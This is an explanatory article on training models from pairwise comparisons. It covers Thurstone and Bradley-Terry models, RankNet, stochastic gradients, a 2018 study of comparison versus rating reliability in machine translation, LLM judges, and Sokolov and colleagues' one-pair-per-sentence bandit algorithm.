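# Training from one sampled pairwise comparison per input

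## Pairwise comparisons, the number of possible pairs, and stochastic gradients

Training from pairwise comparisons fits a machine-learning model to human preferences. In each comparison, a model produces two outputs for one input, such as two English translations of a French sentence, and a person picks the better one. A training algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to make the preferred output more likely relative to the other. Engineers have used such comparisons to train search engines, translation systems and chatbots.

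The output space of an input is the set of all outputs the model could give for it. When the input is a sentence, this set is far too large to compare every pair of outputs or rank them all. One family of methods instead samples a single pair of outputs per input, asks for one judgement on that pair, and takes a small training step based on that noisy judgement.

### Why people compare

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone based a measuring method on the inconsistency of human judgement. An observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens twice may give different answers. In his model, each specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The better specimen wins almost every time if the two are far apart in quality, but the answers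 split if they are close. The proportion of judgements for A over B therefore measures the distance between A and B.

In the simplest version of the law, where all impressions vary equally and independently, that distance is 1.414 times the normal deviate of the proportion (the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies). Suppose judges prefer A in 75% of trials. The deviate is 0.674, so A sits about 0.95 units above B, where one unit is the spread of impressions that a single specimen produces. This calculation requires no physical measurement of the handwriting. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described this independence from physical measurement as perhaps the law's principal characteristic.

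*Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, by Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, cites Thurstone's 1927 paper for the claim that relative feedback helps human decision making. That claim is stronger than Thurstone's argument, which shows how to build a scale from comparisons but leaves open whether comparing is easier or more reliable than rating. A translation study measured this directly in 2018.

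Another reason to use comparisons is the lack of a shared numerical scale. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026) but may still be confident about which of two responses is better. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) hold that in many applications it is hard or even impossible to put quality on a numerical scale.

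The other reason is that the person comparing outputs doesn't have to write a correct answer. Translation systems usually learn from reference translations or from post-edits, in which someone corrects the system's output by hand. Sokolov and colleagues point out that post-edits are expensive and require professional skill, whereas a judge of two translations only has to read them. The drawback is that the learner receives bandit feedback, which gives it information only about the outputs shown. The name comes from the gambler at a row of slot machines, who sees only what the chosen machine pays. The judgements are also open to dispute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, warns that annotators may favour an answer because it is longer, or because it is confident even though it is wrong.

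To test such methods without paying judges, researchers often simulate the judgments with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A difference of 0.01 is one BLEU point. Two sampled translations are compared, and the one with the higher BLEU wins. The learner receives only that outcome, not the reference.

### The Bradley-Terry model

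To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs some assumption about how judgements arise. Most current work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that output a beats output b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If a has a score of 2 and b has a score of 1, a wins 73.1% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95.3%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73.1%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary and can differ for every input.

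The statistician Ralph Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it for chess tournaments in 1929. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasting many samples at once tires the senses. In their notation, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) converts this to a formula in terms of r by setting each item's strength to e raised to the power r.

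One of Bradley's examples is a test of four variants of a food product, with 372 comparisons in all. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted strengths are 0.519 for variant 2 and 0.108 for variant 1, which predict about 116 wins. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but the model can still make a prediction for them because both were compared with variants 1 and 2. Variant 3 has a strength of 0.229 and variant 4 has 0.143, so variant 3 should win about 62% of the time. If the four variants had been split into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data would have held no information about how one group compared with the other.

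The two classic models of pairwise comparison, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, give very similar results in applications, according to Bradley. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares them. In both, each output has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to each value, and the output with the larger sum wins. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula; if it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's.

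A more serious assumption is that one score per output is enough to describe preferences. Preferences can run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a more often than not, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training a Bradley-Terry model then converges to the nearest set of preference probabilities that scores can express, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumption held and 6.6 when it did not, and more data cannot remove all of the second error.

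### Training on every pair of a labelled list

In search engine ranking, the input is a query and the outputs are documents. Early ranking methods trained on exhaustive pairwise supervision (a judgement for every pair of outputs of every input) or something close to it, so they did not need to sample pairs.

Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), introduced the ranking SVM, a variant of the support vector machine, which is a method for separating two classes of examples by as wide a margin as possible. Each document d gets a list of features φ(q, d) that describe its match with the query q, such as the number of words the two have in common. The document's score is the weighted sum w·φ(q, d), and learning means finding the weights w. In its basic form the method starts from a complete target ranking for each training query. Every pair in that ranking, with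 document i above document j, adds one constraint:

w·φ(q, i) ≥ w·φ(q, j) + 1 − ξ.

The slack ξ is the amount by which the weights may violate the constraint, and the objective penalizes it. Without slack, the task would be to find the weights that misorder the fewest pairs, an NP-hard problem for which no one knows an efficient algorithm. A query with 100 ranked documents contributes 4,950 constraints.

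Complete rankings are rarely available, so Joachims also gave a partial version that uses click logs. Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. A user who reads from the top has presumably seen result 2 and skipped it before clicking on 3, so 3 should rank above 2. By the same reasoning, 7 should rank above 2, 4, 5 and 6. One page of results therefore yields five preferences without asking the user for explicit feedback.

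*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) describes RankNet, a neural network that Microsoft researchers built for web search. Its training pairs came from documents that people had rated from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). Any two documents with different ratings for the same query formed a pair. The network computed a score for each document in the pair, and the loss was log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))), where s₁ is the score of the higher-rated document. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-rated document wins. The training set had 384,314 documents, including some unrated ones that the researchers drew at random and treated as poor matches. The full set gave 3,464,289 pairs across 11,336 queries, or roughly 34 documents and 306 pairs per query.

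People graded documents one at a time, and a program derived those 3.5 million comparisons from the grades, so the human work grew with the number of documents while the number of pairs grew much faster. Even so, only about 1% of the returned documents in the test set had a grade. Burges and colleagues could use such sparse grades because their loss does not require the pairs to form a full ranking, or even to be consistent with one another. But the approach requires a finite list that somebody has partly graded, whereas a translation system or a chatbot generates new outputs each time.

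### How many pairs there are

With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each output can be paired with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten outputs make 45 pairs. In one translation experiment by Sokolov and colleagues, the model chose among the 5,000 best candidate translations of each sentence, which make 12,497,500 pairs. Comparing every pair for all 40,444 training sentences would take about 505 billion judgements.

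A ranking does not require comparing every pair, because if a beats b and b beats c, a sorting algorithm can infer that a beats c. But 5,000 items have 5,000! possible orders, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain. Narrowing them to one therefore takes at least log₂(5,000!) answers, or about 54,000. At ten seconds each, a judge would need 150 hours for one sentence.

The minimum also assumes a judge who never errs. When answers are noisy, some comparisons need repeating. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a sorting algorithm chooses which two language models to compare, and people judge that pair repeatedly until the evidence supports a winner. This is practical for a handful of models that remain available while votes are collected, but not for the candidate translations of a sentence that a user wants translated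 once.

The list of 5,000 is a convenient shortlist that the translation system produced beforehand. The full output space is far larger. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 30,000²⁰ sequences of 20 words, about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ were a sensible sentence, more than 10²⁹ would remain.

### One sampled pair as a training step

The way out is to stop treating the pairs as a list to get through and to treat them as a population to sample from. Write the training objective as an average:

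J(w) = average over inputs x, and over pairs (a, b) of outputs for x, of the loss L(w; x, a, b).

The loss L is large when the model with parameters w is inconsistent with the person's judgement on that pair. The two outputs are drawn from a probability distribution called the pair sampler, which determines how much each pair counts in the average. The gradient of J is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers J. Computing the exact gradient requires a judgement on every pair. The algorithm instead draws one input and one pair, obtains one judgement, and computes the gradient g from that sample alone. It then updates w to w − γg, where γ is a small step size, and repeats the process with a new sample.

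This is stochastic gradient descent, and g is a stochastic gradient. The idea goes back to *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which gives a procedure for finding the setting at which a noisy experiment produces a desired average response. The procedure adjusts the setting after every run and converges to the right value despite the noise.

Whether such steps make progress depends on the bias and variance of the gradient estimate. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value, here the gradient of J. Its variance is its average squared distance from that value. The convergence analysis in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) requires the estimate to be unbiased at every step and its variance to stay below a fixed bound.

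Suppose an input has three outputs, and therefore three pairs, and the model has one parameter. If the gradients on the three pairs are 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3, the full gradient is their mean, 0.4. A sampler that picks each pair with equal probability never returns exactly 0.4, but it is unbiased because its results average 0.4. Its variance is 0.26, and on average one draw in three moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Averaging several independent draws before each step would divide the variance by the number of draws, but each step would need that many times more judgements.

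If the sampler instead picked the first pair half the time and the others a quarter each, the average would be 0.525. This is also an unbiased estimate, but of a different objective, in which the first pair counts twice as much as each of the others. The choice of sampler therefore partly determines what is optimised. When the model itself samples the pairs, changing w also changes how likely each pair is to be drawn, and the gradient estimate has to include that effect.

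Human inconsistency adds noise to the gradient in the same way as the random choice of pair. Suppose a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scores *a* 1 point above *b*, which gives *a* a 73.1% chance of winning. The step widens this gap in proportion to 0.269 if the person picks *a*, and narrows it in proportion to 0.731 if the person picks *b*. In each case, the factor is the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If people actually prefer *a* 73.1% of the time, the steps cancel on average and the gap stays the same. If they prefer *a* 90% of the time, the average step widens the gap in proportion to 0.169. The steps therefore tend in the right direction, even though any single answer may well be the minority view.

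Sampled gradients are worth using despite their noise, even when all the data is available. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates this with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. A full gradient takes ten times as much computation as on the smaller set and is no better, while a sampled gradient takes the same amount as before. Real data is also repetitive, though less exactly. The paper also explains why progress slows later in training. Far from the best parameters, nearly every sampled gradient points the same way, so steps that need little computation make fast progress. Close to the best parameters, sampled gradients point in different directions, and a step is about as likely to overshoot as to help unless the step size shrinks. The argument for sampling is stronger still with human comparisons, because a full gradient would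 require judgements of every possible pair, which nobody will ever collect.

None of this recovers the ranking for any particular input. One answer about one pair of 5,000 candidates gives at most one of the 54,000 bits needed for a full order, and the next step moves on to a different sentence. Sun and colleagues make the same point about training chatbots, where N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, each response appearing once. Estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of N log N comparisons. Learning is possible because the scores come from features and parameters that all inputs share, much as a sports analyst can rate a new team from its players before its first match. If a judge prefers the translation with the more natural word order in one sentence, the step changes a weight that affects word order in every other sentence.

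How far shared parameters extend a judgement to other outputs depends on which pairs people judged. Pukdee and colleagues proposed a measure called connectivity, the extent to which two scoring functions that agree on the training comparisons must also agree on the test outputs. It generalises the requirement from the taste tests that no group of items may be disconnected from the rest. They trained scoring models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested them all on general-purpose instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another scoring model to label the test pairs. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% accuracy. The two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test and gave 74.0% and 74.8%, although the models trained on them separated good from bad answers by wide margins. The fourth dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity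 but narrower margins, and gave 78.4%. Four datasets are too few to determine how much connectivity and margin size each contribute, but the safety results are consistent with the idea that shared parameters extend a judgement only to outputs that differ in the same ways as the training pairs.

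## Do people compare more reliably than they rate? A translation study from 2018

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people compare machine translations more reliably than they rate them, and found little difference. Many researchers assume that comparisons are more reliable. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing language-model applications, gives the usual reason, that choosing between two answers is simpler than scoring one. Kreutzer and her colleagues wanted to know which kind of feedback would be better after an earlier attempt to train an e-commerce translation system on 148,000 star ratings from users had given disappointing results. Unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

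### The experiment

Two neural translation systems, one trained on general text and the other adapted to TED talks, each translated the same German sentences from TED talks into English. Kreutzer and colleagues selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed a lot in quality, as measured by overlap with a reference translation. Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All were university students fluent in both languages, and none saw the reference translation.

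To test whether raters agreed with themselves, the researchers repeated 100 of the pairs. The rating task therefore had 1,000 items and the comparison task had 500. They split the items into five blocks, with no repeats within a block.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Percentage agreement would be a poor way to compare the two tasks. People who answer at random agree half the time when there are two options but only a fifth of the time when there are five. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

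α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average difference between two judgements of the same item. Dₑ is the average difference between any two judgements in the data, regardless of item. For ratings, the formula squares each difference. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. *AlignSurvey* (2025) gives 0.60 as a commonly accepted threshold.

Suppose one rater gives three translations 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter rater gives them 3, 2 and 1. They agree on the order and the spacing, but their scores differ by 2 on every item, so Dₒ is 4. The average squared difference among all six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0. Standardizing fixes this by subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores and dividing the results by that rater's standard deviation. Both sets of scores become 1, 0 and −1, and alpha rises to 1.

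Comparisons avoid this problem because both raters would pick the same winner in every pair. This is the strongest argument for comparisons, but it is much weaker if ratings can be standardized.

### How well the raters agreed

| Krippendorff's alpha | 5-point ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Agreement after standardizing | 0.282 | not possible |
| Self-consistency, average per rater | 0.401 | 0.509 |
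| Agreement without inconsistent raters | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Agreement without contested items | 0.324 | 0.352 |

Agreement between raters was low and practically the same for ratings and pairwise comparisons. Standardizing the ratings raised agreement by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that raters favoured different parts of the scale. The difference in agreement between standardized ratings and pairwise comparisons was not statistically significant.

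This kind of standardization doesn't work for comparisons, because an answer of "left" or "right" has no level to adjust. Raters may still differ in how they weigh a clumsy phrase against a mistranslated word, or in how readily they choose "no preference", and those differences stay in the data.

Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Individual raters varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the true difference is as large as the observed one, a study would need roughly 55 raters per task to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Raters also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.69 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating.

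The raters who compared pairs agreed with themselves far more than with one another, so some of their disagreement probably came from stable differences in what they valued. Showing a rater the same item twice cannot detect such differences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who judge whether an answer is "helpful". One who always takes the word to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both be perfectly consistent, but they are measuring different things.

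Near-ties were the main difficulty with pairs. In one pair, the translations differed in little more than "offered the people something" and "offered people anything", and the published mean and spread correspond to an 8-to-6 split in which no one chose "no preference". In another pair, by contrast, every rater preferred the translation with "multicellular communities" to the one with "multi-tent communities". Near-ties affect ratings less because a rater who is unsure about a mediocre translation wavers between 3 and 4, a small disagreement on a five-point scale. A rater who is unsure about a pair wavers between opposite choices, the largest disagreement possible.

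The last two rows of the table show that the choice of filter determines which method comes out ahead. Dropping the least self-consistent raters left 8 of 16 for ratings and 5 of 14 for pairs, and put standardized ratings ahead. Dropping the most contested items instead, while keeping at least 70% of the items, put pairs ahead. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) later quoted 0.51 for ratings against 0.39 for pairs and said it is false that comparisons are easier to judge in machine translation. That claim is too strong, because the figures come from 13 selected raters and the unfiltered results show no clear winner.

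### From judgements to a better translation system

A few hundred judged translations are very little data for training a translation system directly. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a network that predicts a score for any translation, and then trained the translation system on its scores. For ratings, they trained the network to predict the average standardized rating. For pairs, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to train it to predict the share of raters who preferred each translation. To prevent overfitting, they drew about 80% of the training batches from a separate set of 90,000 translations with BLEU scores.

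The researchers tested the reward models on 1,314 other translations. A good model should give lower scores to translations that need more edits to match the reference, so its scores should have a strongly negative rank correlation with the edit rate. The correlation was weak for both models, at −0.219 for the one trained on ratings and −0.131 for the one trained on pairs. The translation system began at 27.0 BLEU and reached 28.1 with the ratings model and 27.8 with the pairs model.

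Human inconsistency does not explain why ratings did better. When the researchers replaced the human judgements with simulated ones based on BLEU, the correlations were −0.257 and −0.131, so the pairs model did no better without human noise. Ratings may have done better partly because 800 translations supply 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The test also favoured ratings because it ranked translations of different sentences against one another, and Bradley-Terry scores, unlike ratings, have no common zero point across sentences.

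The BLEU gains are hard to attribute to the human judgements alone, because the study has no result for a reward model trained only on the 90,000 additional translations. Simulated judgements gave almost the same gains as human ones, 28.2 points for ratings and 27.8 for pairs.

Two features of the study's design matter when collecting one judgement per sampled pair. First, the researchers picked pairs with large quality differences, from two different systems. Two samples from a single model will often be more alike, so judgements of them will probably be less reliable than the table suggests. Second, the researchers averaged over several raters. The 8-to-6 pair entered training as 57% against 43%, but a single judgement would have made it a plain win for one side. Training needs more labels when they are that noisy. Ratings also become less useful when judgements are scarce, because a user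 who scores only one translation has no personal mean to subtract.

### Later studies with human judges

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, put the same question to professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three ways, and the researchers converted every judgement to one of three outcomes (first better, second better or tie), so the alphas are directly comparable. When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. When they chose the better of two translations, it was 0.238 and 0.240, close to the 2018 students' alpha. When they marked errors in two translations side by side, it was 0.251 and 0.359.

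Asking for a choice therefore added very little. Seeing both translations while marking errors helped more, at least for German. For Chinese to English, it also raised how often translators consistently marked an error shared by both translations, from 26.8% to 67.5%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side method raised agreement among experts significantly, but plain comparison cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

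Experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them in a study by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. The same 15 experts rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement was measured with Kendall's W, which shows how similar the experts' rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. W uses only the order of the paintings, so a strict expert's low average does not reduce it. The difference more likely arose because five score levels cannot separate the 50 paintings in each category. The advantage persisted when the researchers equalized the number of judgements. But in the main design each expert compared every painting with about 24 others on each criterion, and a learner that sees one pair per input never gets a ranking based on so many comparisons.

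People's judgments of chatbot answers also seem less consistent when the answers are nearly tied. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of them. They repeated their choice in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The lower figure is 17 of 29 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

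Another option is to ask people how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer with dangerous medical advice and one with an obvious spelling mistake would both lose nearly every comparison against a corrected version, so even repeated comparisons would not show which flaw matters more.

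### AI judges

Developers now often use language models as judges, and studies of them reach opposite conclusions. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four models pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% when comparing them. The researchers also rewrote losing answers to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing the content. This reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the verdicts based on scores.

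Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 judged much better when it compared two responses directly than when it scored each one separately from 0 to 100. Across 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference labels was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparisons.

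These results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of pairs. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers in each pair equal in quality, so a tie was correct. Most of Landesberg's pairs did differ in quality, so tied scores lost information. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. Comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test with four candidates that accounted for the resources needed to compare every pair.

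*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how unstable verdicts on close pairs can be. Two older OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict, and on one question 56% did (ties counted as a third outcome). It took 11 repeats for the most common verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict.

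*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that AI judges' absolute scores shift when only the rating scale changes. *MENLO* (2025) combines comparison and rating by showing the judge both answers and asking it to grade each one. This improved grading more than giving the judge examples of graded answers did. Like the side-by-side error marking, this result suggests that much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing the alternative, regardless of what the judge then records.

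### When comparisons are the better choice

Comparisons are most useful when many people each give only a few judgements, as users of a public system do, because their personal rating scales differ and there is too little data to standardize them. The outputs must also differ visibly, and their order for a given input must be all the learner needs.

High agreement on ratings can be misleading in that last case. Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the apparent accuracy came from predicting which prompts tended to get good answers, which does not help a learner choose between two answers to the same prompt.

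If a small, stable group judges many outputs, standardized ratings are about as reliable as comparisons. Unlike comparisons, ratings also show when both outputs are bad.

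## Learning to translate from one sampled pair per sentence (2016)

In 2016 Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Christopher Lo and Stefan Riezler published a method that trains a translation system on one sampled pair of translations per sentence. An earlier method, from *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016), learns from a numerical score for a single translation per sentence. Sokolov and colleagues considered the earlier method too slow for real users and wanted to replace the scores with comparisons. Kreutzer (2020) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* that asking about only one pair also removes the need for reference translations or for experts who judge every pair.

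### The model and the pair distribution

The system is log-linear. It describes each candidate translation y of a sentence by a list of numerical features φ(y) and scores it with the weighted sum w·φ(y). The smaller of the two systems in the experiments has 15 features, including the scores of two language models and a penalty on the number of words. The scores become probabilities through

p_w(y) = exp(w·φ(y)) / Z,

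where Z is the sum of exp(w·φ(y′)) over all candidates y′ for that sentence. A candidate that scores 1 point higher than another is therefore 2.7 times as probable.

For pairs, the model uses the difference between the two scores. The probability of drawing a as the first output and b as the second is

P_w(a, b) = exp(w·φ(a) − w·φ(b)) / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs) = p_w(a) · p_−w(b).

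Here p_−w is the same model with the sign of every weight flipped, so its most probable candidate is the least probable under p_w. The last equality follows from algebra. Since exp(u − v) equals exp(u) · exp(−v), the sum over all pairs splits into a sum over first outputs times a sum over second outputs. This requires only that the pairs include both orders and each candidate paired with itself.

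Sampling is feasible because the pair distribution factorizes. A list of 5,000 candidates has 25 million ordered pairs, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them because it draws *a* from one distribution over the 5,000 candidates and *b* from another. The larger system has far too many candidates to list and keeps them in a hypergraph, a compact structure in which many translations share the same partial translations. The inside-outside algorithm can sum over all of these translations by processing each shared part once. With the factorization, it only has to handle single translations rather than pairs, once with the weights *w* and once with −*w*.

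### The algorithm line by line

The judgement is a loss Δ(a, b) between 0 and 1. Binary feedback is 1 if b is better than a, and 0 otherwise. Continuous feedback also measures how much better b is. If a has a BLEU score of 0.20 and b has 0.35, the binary loss is 1 and the continuous loss is 0.15. If the scores are swapped, both losses are 0.

The objective is the expected loss over the model's own pairs:

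J(w) = average over sentences of the sum over all pairs (a, b) of P_w(a, b) · Δ(a, b).

With binary feedback, J is the probability that the judge prefers the reversed model's output to the model's own, which training should lower. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this objective requires no assumption about how the judge decides.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a step size γ and starting weights w, either zero or the weights of an existing system.
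2. Observe a sentence.
3. Compute m, the average of φ(a) − φ(b) over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its probability P_w(a, b).
4. Draw a from p_w and b from p_−w.
5. Obtain the judgement Δ(a, b).
6. Compute s = Δ(a, b) · (φ(a) − φ(b) − m), replace w with w − γs, and return to line 2.

If the judge prefers a, s is zero and the weights don't change. If the judge prefers b, the step lowers the weights of features that a has more of than b, relative to the average pair. After training, the researchers keep the weights that did best on a separate development set. In use, the system outputs its highest-scoring translation instead of a random draw.

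### Why the estimate is unbiased

The proof has to show that s averages to the gradient of J. In the formula for J, the judgement Δ(a, b) does not depend on w, because changing the weights does not change the quality of two given translations. So only the probability P_w(a, b) has to be differentiated.

Write f for the feature difference φ(a) − φ(b), and Z₂ for the sum of exp(w·f) over all pairs. Then:

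log P_w(a, b) = w·f − log Z₂.

The gradient of w·f is f. The gradient of log Z₂ is the sum of exp(w·f) · f over all pairs, divided by Z₂. This quotient is the average feature difference m, so the gradient of log P_w(a, b) is f − m.

For any positive function, the gradient equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of P_w(a, b) is therefore P_w(a, b) · (f − m), and

gradient of J = average over sentences of the sum over all pairs of P_w(a, b) · Δ(a, b) · (f − m).

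Each term is the probability of drawing a pair times the value of s for that pair, so the sum is the average of s.

The proof also holds for an inconsistent judge. If people prefer b to a 70% of the time, s is an unbiased estimate for the objective in which Δ(a, b) is 0.7.

### An example with three outputs

In a small example, one input has three possible outputs, and a single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 on them. The output with feature 2 is the best and the one with feature 0 is the worst. The weight w starts at 0, so both p_w and p_−w give each output a probability of 1/3, and each of the nine ordered pairs has a probability of 1/9. The average feature difference m is 0.

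| First output, second output | Probability | Binary loss | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1/9 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | 1/9 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 2 | 1/9 | 1 | −2 |
| The other six pairs | 6/9 | 0 | 0 |

The exact gradient is (−1 − 1 − 2)/9 = −4/9. A single draw gives 0 two times in three, which leaves the weight unchanged. Otherwise it gives −1 or −2, which has the right sign but is too large in magnitude.

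Suppose the algorithm draws the worst output first and the best one second. The judge prefers the second, so s is −2. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 0.2. The probability that the model draws the best output rises from 0.333 to 0.402, and the objective J falls from 0.333 to 0.250.

At the new weight, m is 0.265, because the model now tends to draw a higher feature value first. If the same pair came up again, s would be −2.265. The correction would be larger because the pair now contradicts the model's ranking, whereas before the model ranked at random.

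A model that starts out confidently wrong learns very slowly. If w started at −5, the model would draw the worst output first and the best one second about 99% of the time. Then m would be −1.986, almost the same as the feature difference of −2, so s would be only −0.014. The weight would hardly move, even though the judge would object at nearly every step. J is non-convex and has flat stretches like this one, where the loss is high but the gradient is close to zero. It therefore helps to start from a system that already works, as Sokolov and colleagues did for translation.

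### Why the second output comes from the reversed model

With this objective, the system would learn nothing about quality if both outputs were drawn from p_w, even though the judge would then see two translations the system might actually produce. The reason is that a would be worse than b exactly as often as b is worse than a. With strict preferences between different outputs, J would be half the probability that the two draws differ, so the model could lower it by putting all its probability on one output, good or bad. In the example above, the gradient at w = 0 would be zero.

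Flipping the weights for the second draw removes this symmetry. The order of the pair now reflects the model's prediction that a is better, and the judge's answer tests that prediction. If the judge prefers the output from the reversed model, this is evidence of a mistake in the model's ranking. Sokolov and colleagues designed the loss so that training gives low probability to pairs whose order contradicts the judgements.

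The reversed draw also produces pairs that are further apart in the model's scores, which should mean fewer of the near-ties that people judged inconsistently in the 2018 translation study. The drawback is that the user has to read a translation that the system scores low. That translation isn't necessarily nonsense, because it still comes from the candidates the system generated for that sentence, and even the last candidate on a list of the 5,000 best scored higher than many others.

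### The two single-output methods

Sokolov and colleagues compared the pair method with two methods that show the judge one output y at a time. Both draw y from p_w and need a loss Δ(y) between 0 and 1. For translation, this loss was 1 minus the BLEU score.

Expected loss minimization is the earlier method from the paper with Urvoy. Its gradient estimate is

s = Δ(y) · (φ(y) − the average features under p_w).

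The step moves the weights away from the features of y, and it moves them further when the loss is higher. As Sokolov and colleagues put it in their conference slides, the pair method is the same method applied to pairs. The proof above covers both methods once y replaces the pair.

Cross-entropy minimization instead moves the weights towards outputs with a high gain, where the gain is 1 − Δ(y). Its estimate is

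s = (1 − Δ(y)) / p_w(y) · (the average features under p_w − φ(y)).

Dividing by p_w(y) corrects for the model drawing probable outputs more often. The researchers used this objective because it is convex, so it has none of the misleading flat stretches, and by standard convergence theory it should need the fewest steps. But dividing by a small probability produces very large updates. An output with a probability of 0.001 has its gain multiplied by 1,000. The researchers therefore raised any probability below a floor to that floor. In the hypergraph translation experiment the floor was 0.005, which caps the multiplier at 200 but introduces some bias.

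### How many steps each method needed

Sokolov and colleagues tested five settings, simulating all the feedback from known correct answers. In two, a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament proceedings had to adapt to news commentary, using either the fixed list of 5,000 candidates or the hypergraph. The other three started from zero weights. Their tasks were marking the noun phrases in a sentence (noun-phrase chunking), sorting Reuters news stories into four categories (text classification), and reading words handwritten by 150 people.

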